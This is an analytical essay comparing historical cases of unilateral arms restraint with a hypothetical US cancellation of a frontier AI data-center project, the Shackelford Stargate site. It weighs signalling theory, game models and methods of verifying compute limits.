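Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, worked out how a state might use such steps deliberately, in a method he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a Harvard disarmament group that year that the arms race itself gave grounds for hope, because each superpower already responded to the other's moves and so might also reciprocate steps to reduce tension.

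One side announces a series of concessions and invites its rival to respond, without making the first steps depend on an answer. It then carries them out on schedule. If the rival responds with concessions, the first side takes larger steps next. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly but in proportion. The Belfer Center notes that Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger security. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an analysis of the strategy, adds that no step should be too large for the other side to reciprocate.

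Osgood was trying to overcome mistrust. A government that expects hostility can explain away a single concession as a trick or a sign of weakness, but a long series carried out on schedule is harder to dismiss. GRIT therefore relies on many small concessions, whereas a costly signal relies on a single large one. Quek's experiments, in which small costs persuaded people no more than words did, suggest that the early concessions may achieve little.

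Supporters of GRIT usually cite President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. This is a good example of one state answering another's concession, though both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests and could keep testing underground.

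Other Americans doubt that US restraint would lead other nuclear powers to hold back. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) examined the claim that it would, and calls it an enduring theme among critics of American weapons programmes. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, gave the best-known answer to that claim in 1979, when he told Congress, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

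### The battleships of 1922

Capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, were the main measure of naval power after the First World War. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning more when US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. He called for a ten-year freeze on building them and the scrapping of 1.8 million tons of ships, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference*. He named the ships to be scrapped in a speech that the U.S. Naval Institute describes as shocking.

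Hughes offered to scrap 15 American capital ships under construction. He said the United States had spent more than $330 million on them, or roughly $6 billion in today's money. Japan then insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had just completed, so the final treaty let the United States finish two of the 15. It still had to scrap the other 13, along with 15 older ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

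The unfinished ships were the main loss, because they would have been among the most powerful in the world, while most of the older ones were of a type that Britain's *Dreadnought* had made obsolete in 1906. The US Navy sank one of the unfinished ships, the three-quarters-complete *Washington*, as a gunnery target in 1924. It recovered part of the loss by turning two others into aircraft carriers.

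A rival could easily check that the United States kept its word, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreign visitors can see. The treaty also set deadlines for making the discarded ships useless in war.

The other motives were obvious too. Many Americans wanted to spend the money at home, and Congress might well have refused to pay for the whole fleet. In that case, Hughes was offering to give up some ships the United States would never have had.

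Japan accepted anyway. The head of its delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits on Japan's fleet would also bring a smaller, less threatening American one, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. An arms race would also have strained Japan's economy. Katō had to believe that the Americans would scrap the ships if Japan did, but he didn't have to believe they were peaceful. The Americans also relied little on trust, since their codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew how far it would give way.

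The powers scrapped the ships under the Washington Naval Treaty, but they also looked for substitutes. The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, and navies soon competed in building cruisers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Historians still disagree about whether the treaty gave the Pacific a cheaper peace for 14 years or fed the resentment in the Japanese navy that eventually destroyed it.

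### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

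The Soviet Union was already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order.

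Nixon had given up a working programme that his government thought had little military use, and the United States still had its nuclear weapons. A Soviet official could reasonably conclude that the Americans had discarded something they didn't want, or had only pretended to discard it.

The evidence that might have changed such an official's mind came late and covered too little. A Soviet delegation led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories in August 1972, about eight months after the Central Committee's decision. The laboratories' conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Even a thorough tour could only have shown that work had stopped in those buildings. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reports that Soviet weapons scientists later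 recalled officers telling them at security briefings that the United States was still developing germ weapons. The usual explanation was that the work had moved to companies and universities.

The most senior Soviet intelligence officers probably knew that the American programme had ended. Zilinskas thinks they would have seen the raw reports showing this, but wouldn't necessarily have passed them on. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American abilities, which helped the armed forces get money.

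Some American officials made matters worse. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House's National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

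Historians disagree about how much harm those messages did, and Leitenberg seems to have changed his emphasis. In a 2012 history of the programme, he and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The two views are compatible if the messages influenced which germs the Soviets produced rather than whether they had a programme. Leitenberg also points out that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they start in 1986, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

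Zilinskas explains the expansion mostly by domestic causes. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up and found that the state would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. He needed a military ally and found one in Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the germ programme.

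Some officers already considered germ weapons useless beside nuclear ones, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans were lying. If so, Nixon's decision did figure in the Soviet debate, but the people who benefited from disbelieving it won.

### Carter's cancelled bomber

President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 on 30 June 1977. The bomber had been in development for about 11 years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980). The air force had planned to buy 244 at more than $100 million each, a total of over $24 billion. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* reported that no president had cancelled so large a weapon so close to production.

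The cancellation was public, but it was hard to interpret as restraint. Carter had called the bomber wasteful as a candidate, and early in 1977 his defence department had already proposed cutting that year's order from eight aircraft to five (Brown, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*). When he cancelled it, he said it was unnecessary and too expensive. He instead ordered cruise missiles, which cost less than $1 million each, for the air force's older B-52 bombers. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* cites Pentagon planners who thought that B-52s armed with these missiles would penetrate Soviet air defences just as well for at least 20% less.

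Soviet leaders feared the cruise missile more than any other American weapon, so they had little reason to welcome the change. Time expected the change to make a new arms treaty harder to negotiate. The Soviet Union cancelled nothing comparable and kept developing its own large bomber, the Tu-160, which first flew in 1981.

Some American observers were more willing to see the decision as restraint. Two Harvard scholars told The Harvard Crimson that they welcomed it as a step towards limiting arms, though one admitted he didn't know the details of the bomber.

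Carter's critics thought he could have traded the B-1 bomber for Soviet concessions instead of simply cancelling it. They may have been right, but nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have offered. In 1981 President Reagan revived the programme and ordered 100 bombers, so anyone in Moscow who had trusted the cancellation to last would have been wrong within five years. The Pentagon was also secretly developing aircraft that radar could barely detect. Accounts differ on how much this influenced Carter, but if it did, he was giving up less than he seemed to be.

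### The Soviet test moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He first planned to halt tests until the end of the year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* lists the extensions that followed: to the end of March 1986, then until the next American test, and then, after the Chernobyl accident, to 6 August. He extended the halt a fourth time, to 1 January 1987.

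The United States kept testing nuclear weapons throughout the Soviet moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months, and had carried out 16 tests by September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

Gorbachev had therefore delayed the testing programme without ending it. The Soviet government said the pause had meant "serious sacrifices" for its security, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. American officials replied that the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests just before the pause. Both claims could be true, but the pace of testing in 1987 suggests that the sites and staff had stayed ready.

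The Reagan administration's public objection was that limits on nuclear testing required better verification. The White House reply published by the Reagan Library (1985) made this argument and pointed out that Reagan had invited Soviet experts to measure an American test. But Time noted that instruments outside the Soviet Union could already detect most underground explosions. In 1986 the Soviet government also let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near its main test site in Kazakhstan.

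The main obstacle to a test ban was probably that the US administration wanted new weapons and needed tests to develop them, not that a ban would be hard to verify. When Gorbachev offered to refrain from testing for as long as the United States did, a White House spokesman replied that nuclear weapons would remain an important part of American defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. Even perfect monitoring wouldn't have changed that answer. Van der Vink and Paine also argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in monitoring so that testing could continue.

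Officials and historians have interpreted Gorbachev's motives differently. FBIS (1986), an American government service that analysed foreign broadcasts, judged that he designed the August extension mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. It also noticed that he was working unusually hard to justify the pause to his own public, which suggests that it did him some political harm at home. The historian Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes him as morally revolted by nuclear weapons. Both accounts could be true, since a sincere leader could also want good publicity.

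The 1985 Soviet pause may have had some effect later. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations on testing. Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium in October 1991, and this time the United States followed in 1992. Both countries signed a complete test ban in 1996, and Lewis credits the 1991 moratorium with leading to the negotiations for it. The Soviet step in 1991 was much the same as in 1985, but the Cold War was now over and Congress had turned against testing.

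### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, and take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures on 5 October.

The two leaders also cancelled weapons that were still in development. Bush dropped the mobile versions of two long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. Gorbachev's cancellations were nearly the same. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary*, by Gorbachev's adviser, reproduces a paper that Gorbachev gave Bush later that month. It lists as discontinued a compact mobile missile, a modified short-range missile for bombers and improvements to rail-based missiles.

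Some of the nuclear cuts that Bush and Gorbachev announced required little sacrifice. The National Security Archive (2016) argues that nuclear weapons on ships had never served American interests, since the United States had far more coastline to protect than the Soviet Union did. The CIA noticed that Gorbachev's figures included missiles he had already deactivated, according to The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. The Soviet army had begun bringing tactical weapons back from the outlying republics before Bush's announcement.

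Besides goodwill, both presidents had an urgent reason to act. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August, and neither wanted its smaller nuclear weapons scattered among new states or armed groups. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, mention that a political movement in Azerbaijan tried to seize some of these weapons. Gorbachev also needed American support and lower military spending.

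The promises had no verification system, no agreed starting figures and no shared meaning. Both sides had said they would move some weapons to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that could use them, while the Russians meant any store run by a particular department of their defence ministry, which could be at a naval base. Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty with verification, but the United States wasn't ready to negotiate one.

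Even so, Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons, and consider these cuts deeper than any treaty has achieved. Russia announced in 2004 that it no longer felt bound by the promises, but it continued to carry them out. In 2018 it called them "fully relevant" again. Russia's claim to have cut 75% of its stockpile is hard to assess because it never said how many weapons it had started with.

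Sokov and Potter attribute Bush's decision to a combination of pressures, including the collapse of the Soviet Union, budgets and the wishes of allies. Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, put more weight on Bush himself. They draw on prospect theory, which holds that people accept more risk when they believe they face a loss. The disagreement matters for anyone hoping to repeat the success, because if it depended on Bush's own attitude to risk, another president in the same position might have waited.

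### Why rivals matched some steps and not others

GRIT predicts these outcomes rather badly. Gorbachev's moratorium followed it most closely but failed. He announced the moratorium publicly, invited a response and extended it four times without getting one. Bush's withdrawals were much larger than the cautious first step Osgood recommended, yet they worked within days. Hughes offered to scrap American ships only if the other countries scrapped theirs, so his offer was not unilateral.

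Osgood's defenders could reply that he advised varying the concessions, whereas Gorbachev kept repeating the one the Reagan administration least wanted to match. Gorbachev did better when he turned to other concessions. In December 1987 the two countries signed the INF treaty, which banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe it as all the Soviets could salvage from a much larger disarmament proposal. That outcome is consistent with Osgood's advice, but it also shows that the American response depended heavily on what the United States already wanted.

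Visibility helped each side believe that the other's step was real, but it didn't make them respond. The Soviet Union knew that Carter had cancelled the B-1, and the United States could detect that Soviet testing had stopped, yet neither reciprocated. Germ weapons were harder to verify, because the Soviets could watch a laboratory close without learning whether another had opened. In 1991 both sides made nuclear cuts that the other couldn't fully check, because each mainly wanted the weapons under control.

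An ulterior motive can make a state's restraint weaker evidence of goodwill, but it can also make a rival more likely to match that restraint if the rival shares the motive. The United States wanted to save money in 1922, and so did Japan. Fear that Soviet weapons would go astray likewise moved both Bush and Gorbachev to act. But the money Carter saved by cancelling a bomber gave the Soviet Union no reason to cancel one of its own.

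The effect of a cancellation also depended on what the state did next. Carter replaced the B-1 with the weapon the Soviet Union feared most, so cancelling the bomber hardly reduced the threat. Soviet officials suspected that Nixon had merely moved his programme. Even the successful naval treaty shifted some of the competition to cruisers. To judge what a state has given up, a rival has to look at how that state uses the money, people and equipment it has freed.

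A rival state also contains people with different interests. Smirnov had a programme to protect, and American weapons designers wanted to run tests. They advised the leaders who decided how to respond to an opponent's restraint, and were likely to interpret that restraint in whatever way kept their own work going.

### How little five cases can prove

The five cases are a small sample, they weren't drawn at random, and four of them involve the same two rivals. Even for a random sample, two successes in five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for the true success rate. The cases also differ in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of visibility, for example, from that of the relationship between the two countries.

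It is also unclear which cases count as successes. The test moratorium would have seemed a failure in 1987, but by 1996 it might be seen as the start of a test ban. Nixon's decision helped to produce a treaty that most of the world joined, though the Soviet Union cheated on it. A generous count would give four successes, but a strict one might exclude even the 1991 case because the Soviet Union needed to withdraw many of those weapons anyway.

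The cases are also famous, which probably distorts the sample, because historians write about dramatic speeches and betrayals. A state that quietly dropped a weapon and got no response would leave them little to study, as would two states that held back together without publicity. Leaving out such cases could make restraint look either more or less effective than it was.

Later attempts to repeat the success of 1991 had mixed results. In 2001 George W. Bush proposed deep cuts in nuclear arsenals without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin agreed to match them but wanted a treaty, and the two signed a very short one in 2002. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested another cut of about a third, by joint declaration. According to Sokov and Potter, Russia refused to discuss it unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

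## Setting the test for a forgone AI project

When one superpower cancelled a weapon, the other had to work out what its rival had given up, why, and where the money and people had gone. A government whose rival gave up a frontier AI project would face the same questions. It would find the last one harder to answer than it was for battleships, because chips are easy to move.

A rival could learn much about a government's intentions from a forgone AI project only if the project met eight conditions, and no known case meets them all. The easiest way to fail the test is to move the chips elsewhere. If Washington canceled a $53 billion data center and the same chips began running in other buildings six months later, it would lose only about a tenth of the computing power it appeared to give up.

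### Eight conditions and what each guards against

1. A credible plan existed. Somebody had signed contracts, found the money or started building. Otherwise a government could take credit for dropping an idea that nobody was going to carry out, such as the federal AGI programme that a commission recommended in 2024.
2. The project would have been at the frontier when it opened. This rules out obsolete capacity, like most of the older battleships that navies scrapped after 1922.
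3. The national government made the choice. This rules out a company's caution about its own model, or a state regulator's dispute over electricity prices.
4. The loss was real. Abandoning a site that would have lost money anyway is an ordinary business decision.
5. No other motive explains it. Developers often drop or delay projects because of cost, power shortages or angry neighbours. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* puts the value of AI data-center projects cancelled or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 at $130 billion. One developer withdrew a site in East Texas that July and blamed the governor's tougher stance on rural projects, according to Huff (2026), in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*.
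6. The capacity did not move elsewhere. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene, but Microsoft took the site next door and the country lost nothing.
7. The rival can check. Otherwise a racing government could announce a cancellation and carry on in secret.
8. Reversal would be slow or visible. Otherwise a government could resume as soon as its rival relaxed. Texas froze data-center permits in August 2026 and was approving them again by late November, as Haslam (2026) reported in *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

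These conditions are matters of degree, and a government that fails one may still get a response. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev both had an obvious motive besides goodwill, and each still matched the other's nuclear cuts. A mixed motive matters most to a rival trying to judge the other country's intentions, and may not matter to one that mainly wants that country to have less frontier computing.

### Cancelling the Shackelford site

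Suppose Washington ordered OpenAI's partners to abandon the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, at the end of 2026. Epoch AI projects that the finished site would cost $53.0 billion and have 1,400 MW of IT power and the computing power of 3.6 million H100s. That is more AI computing power than Chinese officials counted in all of China in September 2026, on the most likely reading of their figures.

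The cancellation would meet several of the conditions easily. The plan was credible, since builders were already putting up the steel frames of three buildings in April 2026. The site would have more than three times Abilene's current computing power, so it would probably count as a frontier project when its buildings open in 2027 and 2028. Anyone with satellite images could see that construction had stopped.

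It is less clear that the United States would lose much. No chips were running at the site in July, and Oracle, which is to own them, could install them elsewhere. The four other unfinished Stargate sites of a gigawatt or more have a combined planned capacity of 6.1 GW and would have to grow by a third to absorb Shackelford's 2 GW. OpenAI's 10 GW campus in Ohio could take all of it with a fifth of its planned power. If Oracle cancelled its order instead, Nvidia could sell the chips to another American company.

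A rough measure of the loss is the H100-equivalent-year, the work one H100 could do running for a year. If the whole site opened at once, it would supply 18.1 million of these over its first five years. The table shows how many the country would lose over those five years, depending on what happened to the chips.

| What happens to the chips | H100-equivalent-years lost | Share of the site's total |
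|---|---|---|
| No American site ever gets them or replacements | 18.1 million | 100% |
| Other American sites get them two years late | 7.2 million | 40% |
| Other American sites get them six months late | 1.8 million | 10% |
| Other American sites get them on time | 0 | 0% |

A real cancellation would probably fall between the two middle rows. A completely new replacement would cause a long delay, since Epoch AI found that large sites typically take at least two years to build. Extra buildings at sites already under construction could open sooner. Developers would lose the land, steel and labour they had already paid for in Shackelford County. But chips are the largest cost in an AI data center, so most of the $53 billion would go to the same equipment at another site.

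A rival would learn more from a finished site left switched off than from a cancelled one. Unpowered chips in a known building can't be working anywhere else, and their owner has already paid for them. Shackelford's first building should hold about 308,000 H100-equivalents and cost $5.3 billion. Leaving it off for a year would take more computing power from the United States than cancelling it and installing its chips elsewhere six months late. The owner could turn the chips back on quickly, but heat from the cooling equipment would show that they were running.

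### What a cancellation would do to the odds

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much these conditions matter. Take the same observer as before, who starts with a probability of 0.30 that a government would hold back if its rival did. Suppose that a willing government has a 0.10 chance of cancelling a frontier project, and an unwilling one a 0.01 chance. After seeing a cancellation, the observer should believe that the government is willing with probability

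(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.030 / 0.037 ≈ 0.81.

No buildout could change the observer's probability nearly as much. But this result depends on unwilling governments almost never cancelling such projects. If an unwilling government had a 0.08 chance of cancelling because of a shortage of money or power, the same observation would raise the observer's probability from 0.30 to only 0.35.

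The second calculation makes the probability a little too low, because willing governments also run short of money and electricity. If those shortages added 0.07 to both chances, the probability would rise to 0.48. The table includes this case and two others, again with invented numbers.

| Kind of cancellation | Chance if willing | Chance if unwilling | 0.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else explains it | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
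| Thrift or a power shortage could explain it, for unwilling governments only | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Thrift or a power shortage could explain it, for both kinds | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| The government announces it, but nobody can check | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| The chips simply go to another site | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

In the last row, both chances are high because a government that loses almost nothing by cancelling a site might do it for the publicity, whatever its intentions.

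A government that wants to signal restraint should therefore give up a project that is going well. Cancelling the Stargate site in New Mexico, which has no pipeline to supply its power, would persuade hardly anyone. Closing Abilene, where the chips are running and OpenAI wants all of them, would be very hard to explain as a way to save money. Governments will prefer to cancel projects that are already in trouble, so the cancellations a rival is most likely to see are the weakest evidence of restraint.

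### Why an aggressive government might pay too

The calculation that gave 0.81 assumed that an unwilling government would rarely give up a frontier project. Patell and Guest give a reason to doubt that. They consider a state that may soon have AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals and wants to avoid being attacked before then. Such a state benefits from looking harmless whatever its intentions, and an aggressive one benefits more because it plans to use its power later.

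They prove the point with a simple game. One state is either restrained or aggressive, and only that state knows which. It can incur a sunk cost to suggest that it is restrained. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both of them. If the rival does not attack, the first state gets powerful AI, which an aggressive state can use to dominate.

For example, suppose that war would mean a loss of 10 for the first state, and that domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. If accepting the sunk cost prevents the war, a restrained state would accept up to 10 to avoid that loss. An aggressive state would accept up to 60, because it avoids the same loss and also gains 50. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. Raising the sunk cost above 10 doesn't help, because the restrained state would refuse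 it before the aggressive state did.

Two other problems would weaken even a better signal. First, powerful AI would shift the balance of power, so a state's behaviour while others can still punish it is weak evidence of what it would do once they can't. Second, sums that look enormous today might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The $53 billion for Shackelford would be a poor guarantee if a government could give it up to help win an advantage worth trillions.

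The other problem, which Patell and Guest call type shift, is that the government that sends the signal may not be the one that later decides whether to honour it. A new leader may take over, or power may change the current one. In their model, the rival stays peaceful only if the chance of a restrained state turning aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a 10% chance. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and Reagan revived the bomber that Carter had cancelled, so Beijing might well put the chance above 10%.

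### Ways around the problem

Patell and Guest leave open the possibility that reassurance could work. Their game assumes the rival is sure that powerful AI is coming and would be decisive, but they expect real adversaries to be much less certain. In the example above, if Beijing thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the United States would ever have such AI, it could tolerate a 50% chance of an aggressive turn, so a modest signal might be enough to reassure it.

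Another approach is to make the penalty depend on what the sender does later. If the penalty for breaking a promise were greater than the 50 an aggressive state would gain from domination, the state would keep its promise. Its rival still wouldn't know its intentions, but would have much less reason to care about them. A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful.

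Reducible costs do not depend on voters. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its commitment. The same arrangement could support restraint in building. The host would switch off the chips if an American developer exceeded an agreed training limit.

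Quek's experiments give some reason to think people would find this convincing. Participants rated the credibility of a threat from 0 to 6. The average was 3.11 when the sender had paid nothing, 4.04 when it had paid a small cost it could recover by keeping its word, and 4.95 when that cost was large. But the participants were 1,707 American adults judging threats of war, and officials may judge promises to hold back differently.

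Nobody knows how many chips would need to be held in escrow abroad, and a state with overwhelming military power might take them back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

The most reliable approach is to make the feared act impossible, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. They mostly discuss building AI systems that would be unable or unwilling to help dominate other countries, and find that this is technically very hard. Giving up frontier development altogether would be a blunter way to provide that guarantee.

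A forgone project could fall anywhere between a sunk cost and a foreclosure guarantee. If cancelling one site cut an aggressive state's expected gain from 50 to 45, the state would still be 55 better off cancelling it and avoiding war, so it would imitate a restrained state as readily as before. If the state gave up every frontier project, its expected gain would fall to almost nothing, and its rival would have little to fear whatever the state's intentions. The share of a country's frontier effort that a forgone project removes therefore matters more than the project's price. Shackelford accounts for about 18% of the computing power planned for the seven original Stargate sites, and a smaller share of the country's total.

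### Signals that cost honest governments too

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why peaceful states may find it harder to prove their intentions than determined states do. A state that really will fight can threaten to do so in public without harming itself, because only a bluffing state would have to back down. A peaceful state has few such signals. If it cuts its forces, it becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to everyone else, even though its intentions are honest.

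Honest states therefore tend to send small signals, which dishonest ones can easily copy. An American government that gave up a frontier project would have less computing power for defending its networks, not only against China but also against Russia and criminals. An honest government might reasonably offer Beijing something smaller instead, such as the incident channel, but a government that was racing would offer that too.

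Yoder also points out that a rival may not know what a signal is about. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of trade routes or national identity, and the United States cares about some of these much more than others. A cancelled data center would be just as ambiguous, because the reason could be AI risk, electricity bills or trade talks. A government that wanted credit for caution would encourage the view that it was AI risk.

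An equal limit can also be a poor signal of peaceful goals. Yoder argues that an arms agreement is evidence of such goals only if it favours the other side, because an aggressive state would also sign one that left it ahead. If Washington offered to freeze both countries' computing power, Beijing could reasonably see the offer as an attempt to keep the American lead, even if it was sincere.

Yoder still thinks reassurance can work, and one of the suggested methods is for a state to keep up some limited opposition whatever its rival does. The rival then gains less by pretending to be peaceful, so its concessions become more believable. American export controls could have this effect. A Chinese decision to give up a frontier project would be more convincing if Beijing knew the controls would stay in place anyway, though Beijing would also have less reason to give one up.

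### A site, a training cap and a programme

Cancelling a site is only one way to give up a frontier project. A government could also cap the computation any developer may use to train a model, or dismantle a whole programme, including its research team, software, models and chips.

A cap on the largest training runs leaves the chips free to serve paying customers, so it costs the country much less revenue than closing a site. That may make it a better signal of caution. Closing a site costs both cautious and racing governments revenue, but a cap mainly hurts a racing government, because those runs are what it wants most.

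The size of the cap would matter a great deal. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the computation that a customer has used:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds of use

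An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. If one training run could use the entire finished Shackelford site, it would reach 10²⁷ calculations in about eight days. A cap could therefore forbid most of what makes such a site valuable for frontier work without removing any chips.

A dismantled programme would be slower to rebuild than a halted site, because the researchers would have found other jobs. But dismantling works best before the most powerful model exists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a government may be unable to prove that it has deleted a trained model. The leading models that anyone can download are only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips are enough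 to run it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, but this difficulty doesn't depend on those views.

### What a rival could check

The table lists what four methods could confirm about each kind of forgone project, and what they would miss.

| Method | Cancelled site | Capped training run | Dismantled programme |
|---|---|---|---|
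| Satellites | Confirm that building has stopped or cooling is off; miss where the chips went | Confirm the size of large sites; miss what the chips are doing | Confirm that known large sites are idle; miss staff, software and small sites |
| Power data | Confirm that the site draws no power; miss off-grid sites | Sensors near the chips could distinguish training from other work; grid data alone usually couldn't | Confirm that known sites are off; miss research that needs little power |
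| Chip tracking | Confirms whether the chips moved; misses untracked chips | Confirms how many chips a developer has; misses how it uses them | Confirms where the hardware went; misses copied models |
| Inspections | Confirm that halls are empty or chips are off; miss undeclared sites | Confirm the size of declared runs, with enough access; miss secret runs | Confirm that offices have closed; cannot prove that nobody kept a copy |

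Satellites are most useful for checking a cancelled site, and using them requires nobody's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these have distinctive cooling equipment. In a test they cite, image-recognition software found every data center above that size and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. Shackelford would be 140 times the 10 MW threshold, so Beijing could easily confirm that it had closed.

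Satellites can't show that nobody has built a replacement in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten say analysts cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state works to conceal them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far to an owner. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 3% of Shackelford's planned computing power, but within three months it could exceed the two lowest of the four proposed training limits.

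Electricity use could narrow that gap. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, report that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 MW. They warn that a state might supply this without the public grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a similar amount of power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, finds that records from the American grid could expose even small undeclared clusters that had their own electricity meters. Inspectors would have to look for clusters that shared a meter with a larger business. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors already make.

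A foreign government would need access to those records, while satellite monitoring requires no such access. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share. That may be true of a regional power company's data, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon or the Chinese army handing over electricity records for its bases.

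Sensors attached to the chips could help enforce a cap. In the experiments reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the current a chip draws to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work almost every time. The method first requires an honest recording of the permitted work, and it can fail without warning if the operator corrupts that recording. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the start of monitoring as well as check its results.

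A cancelled site is weak evidence that a project was forgone, because the chips may have gone to another site. Chip tracking could show whether they did. Shackelford's first building should open in August 2027, so a tracking system that started soon could follow many of its chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips are much easier to track than old ones, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory.

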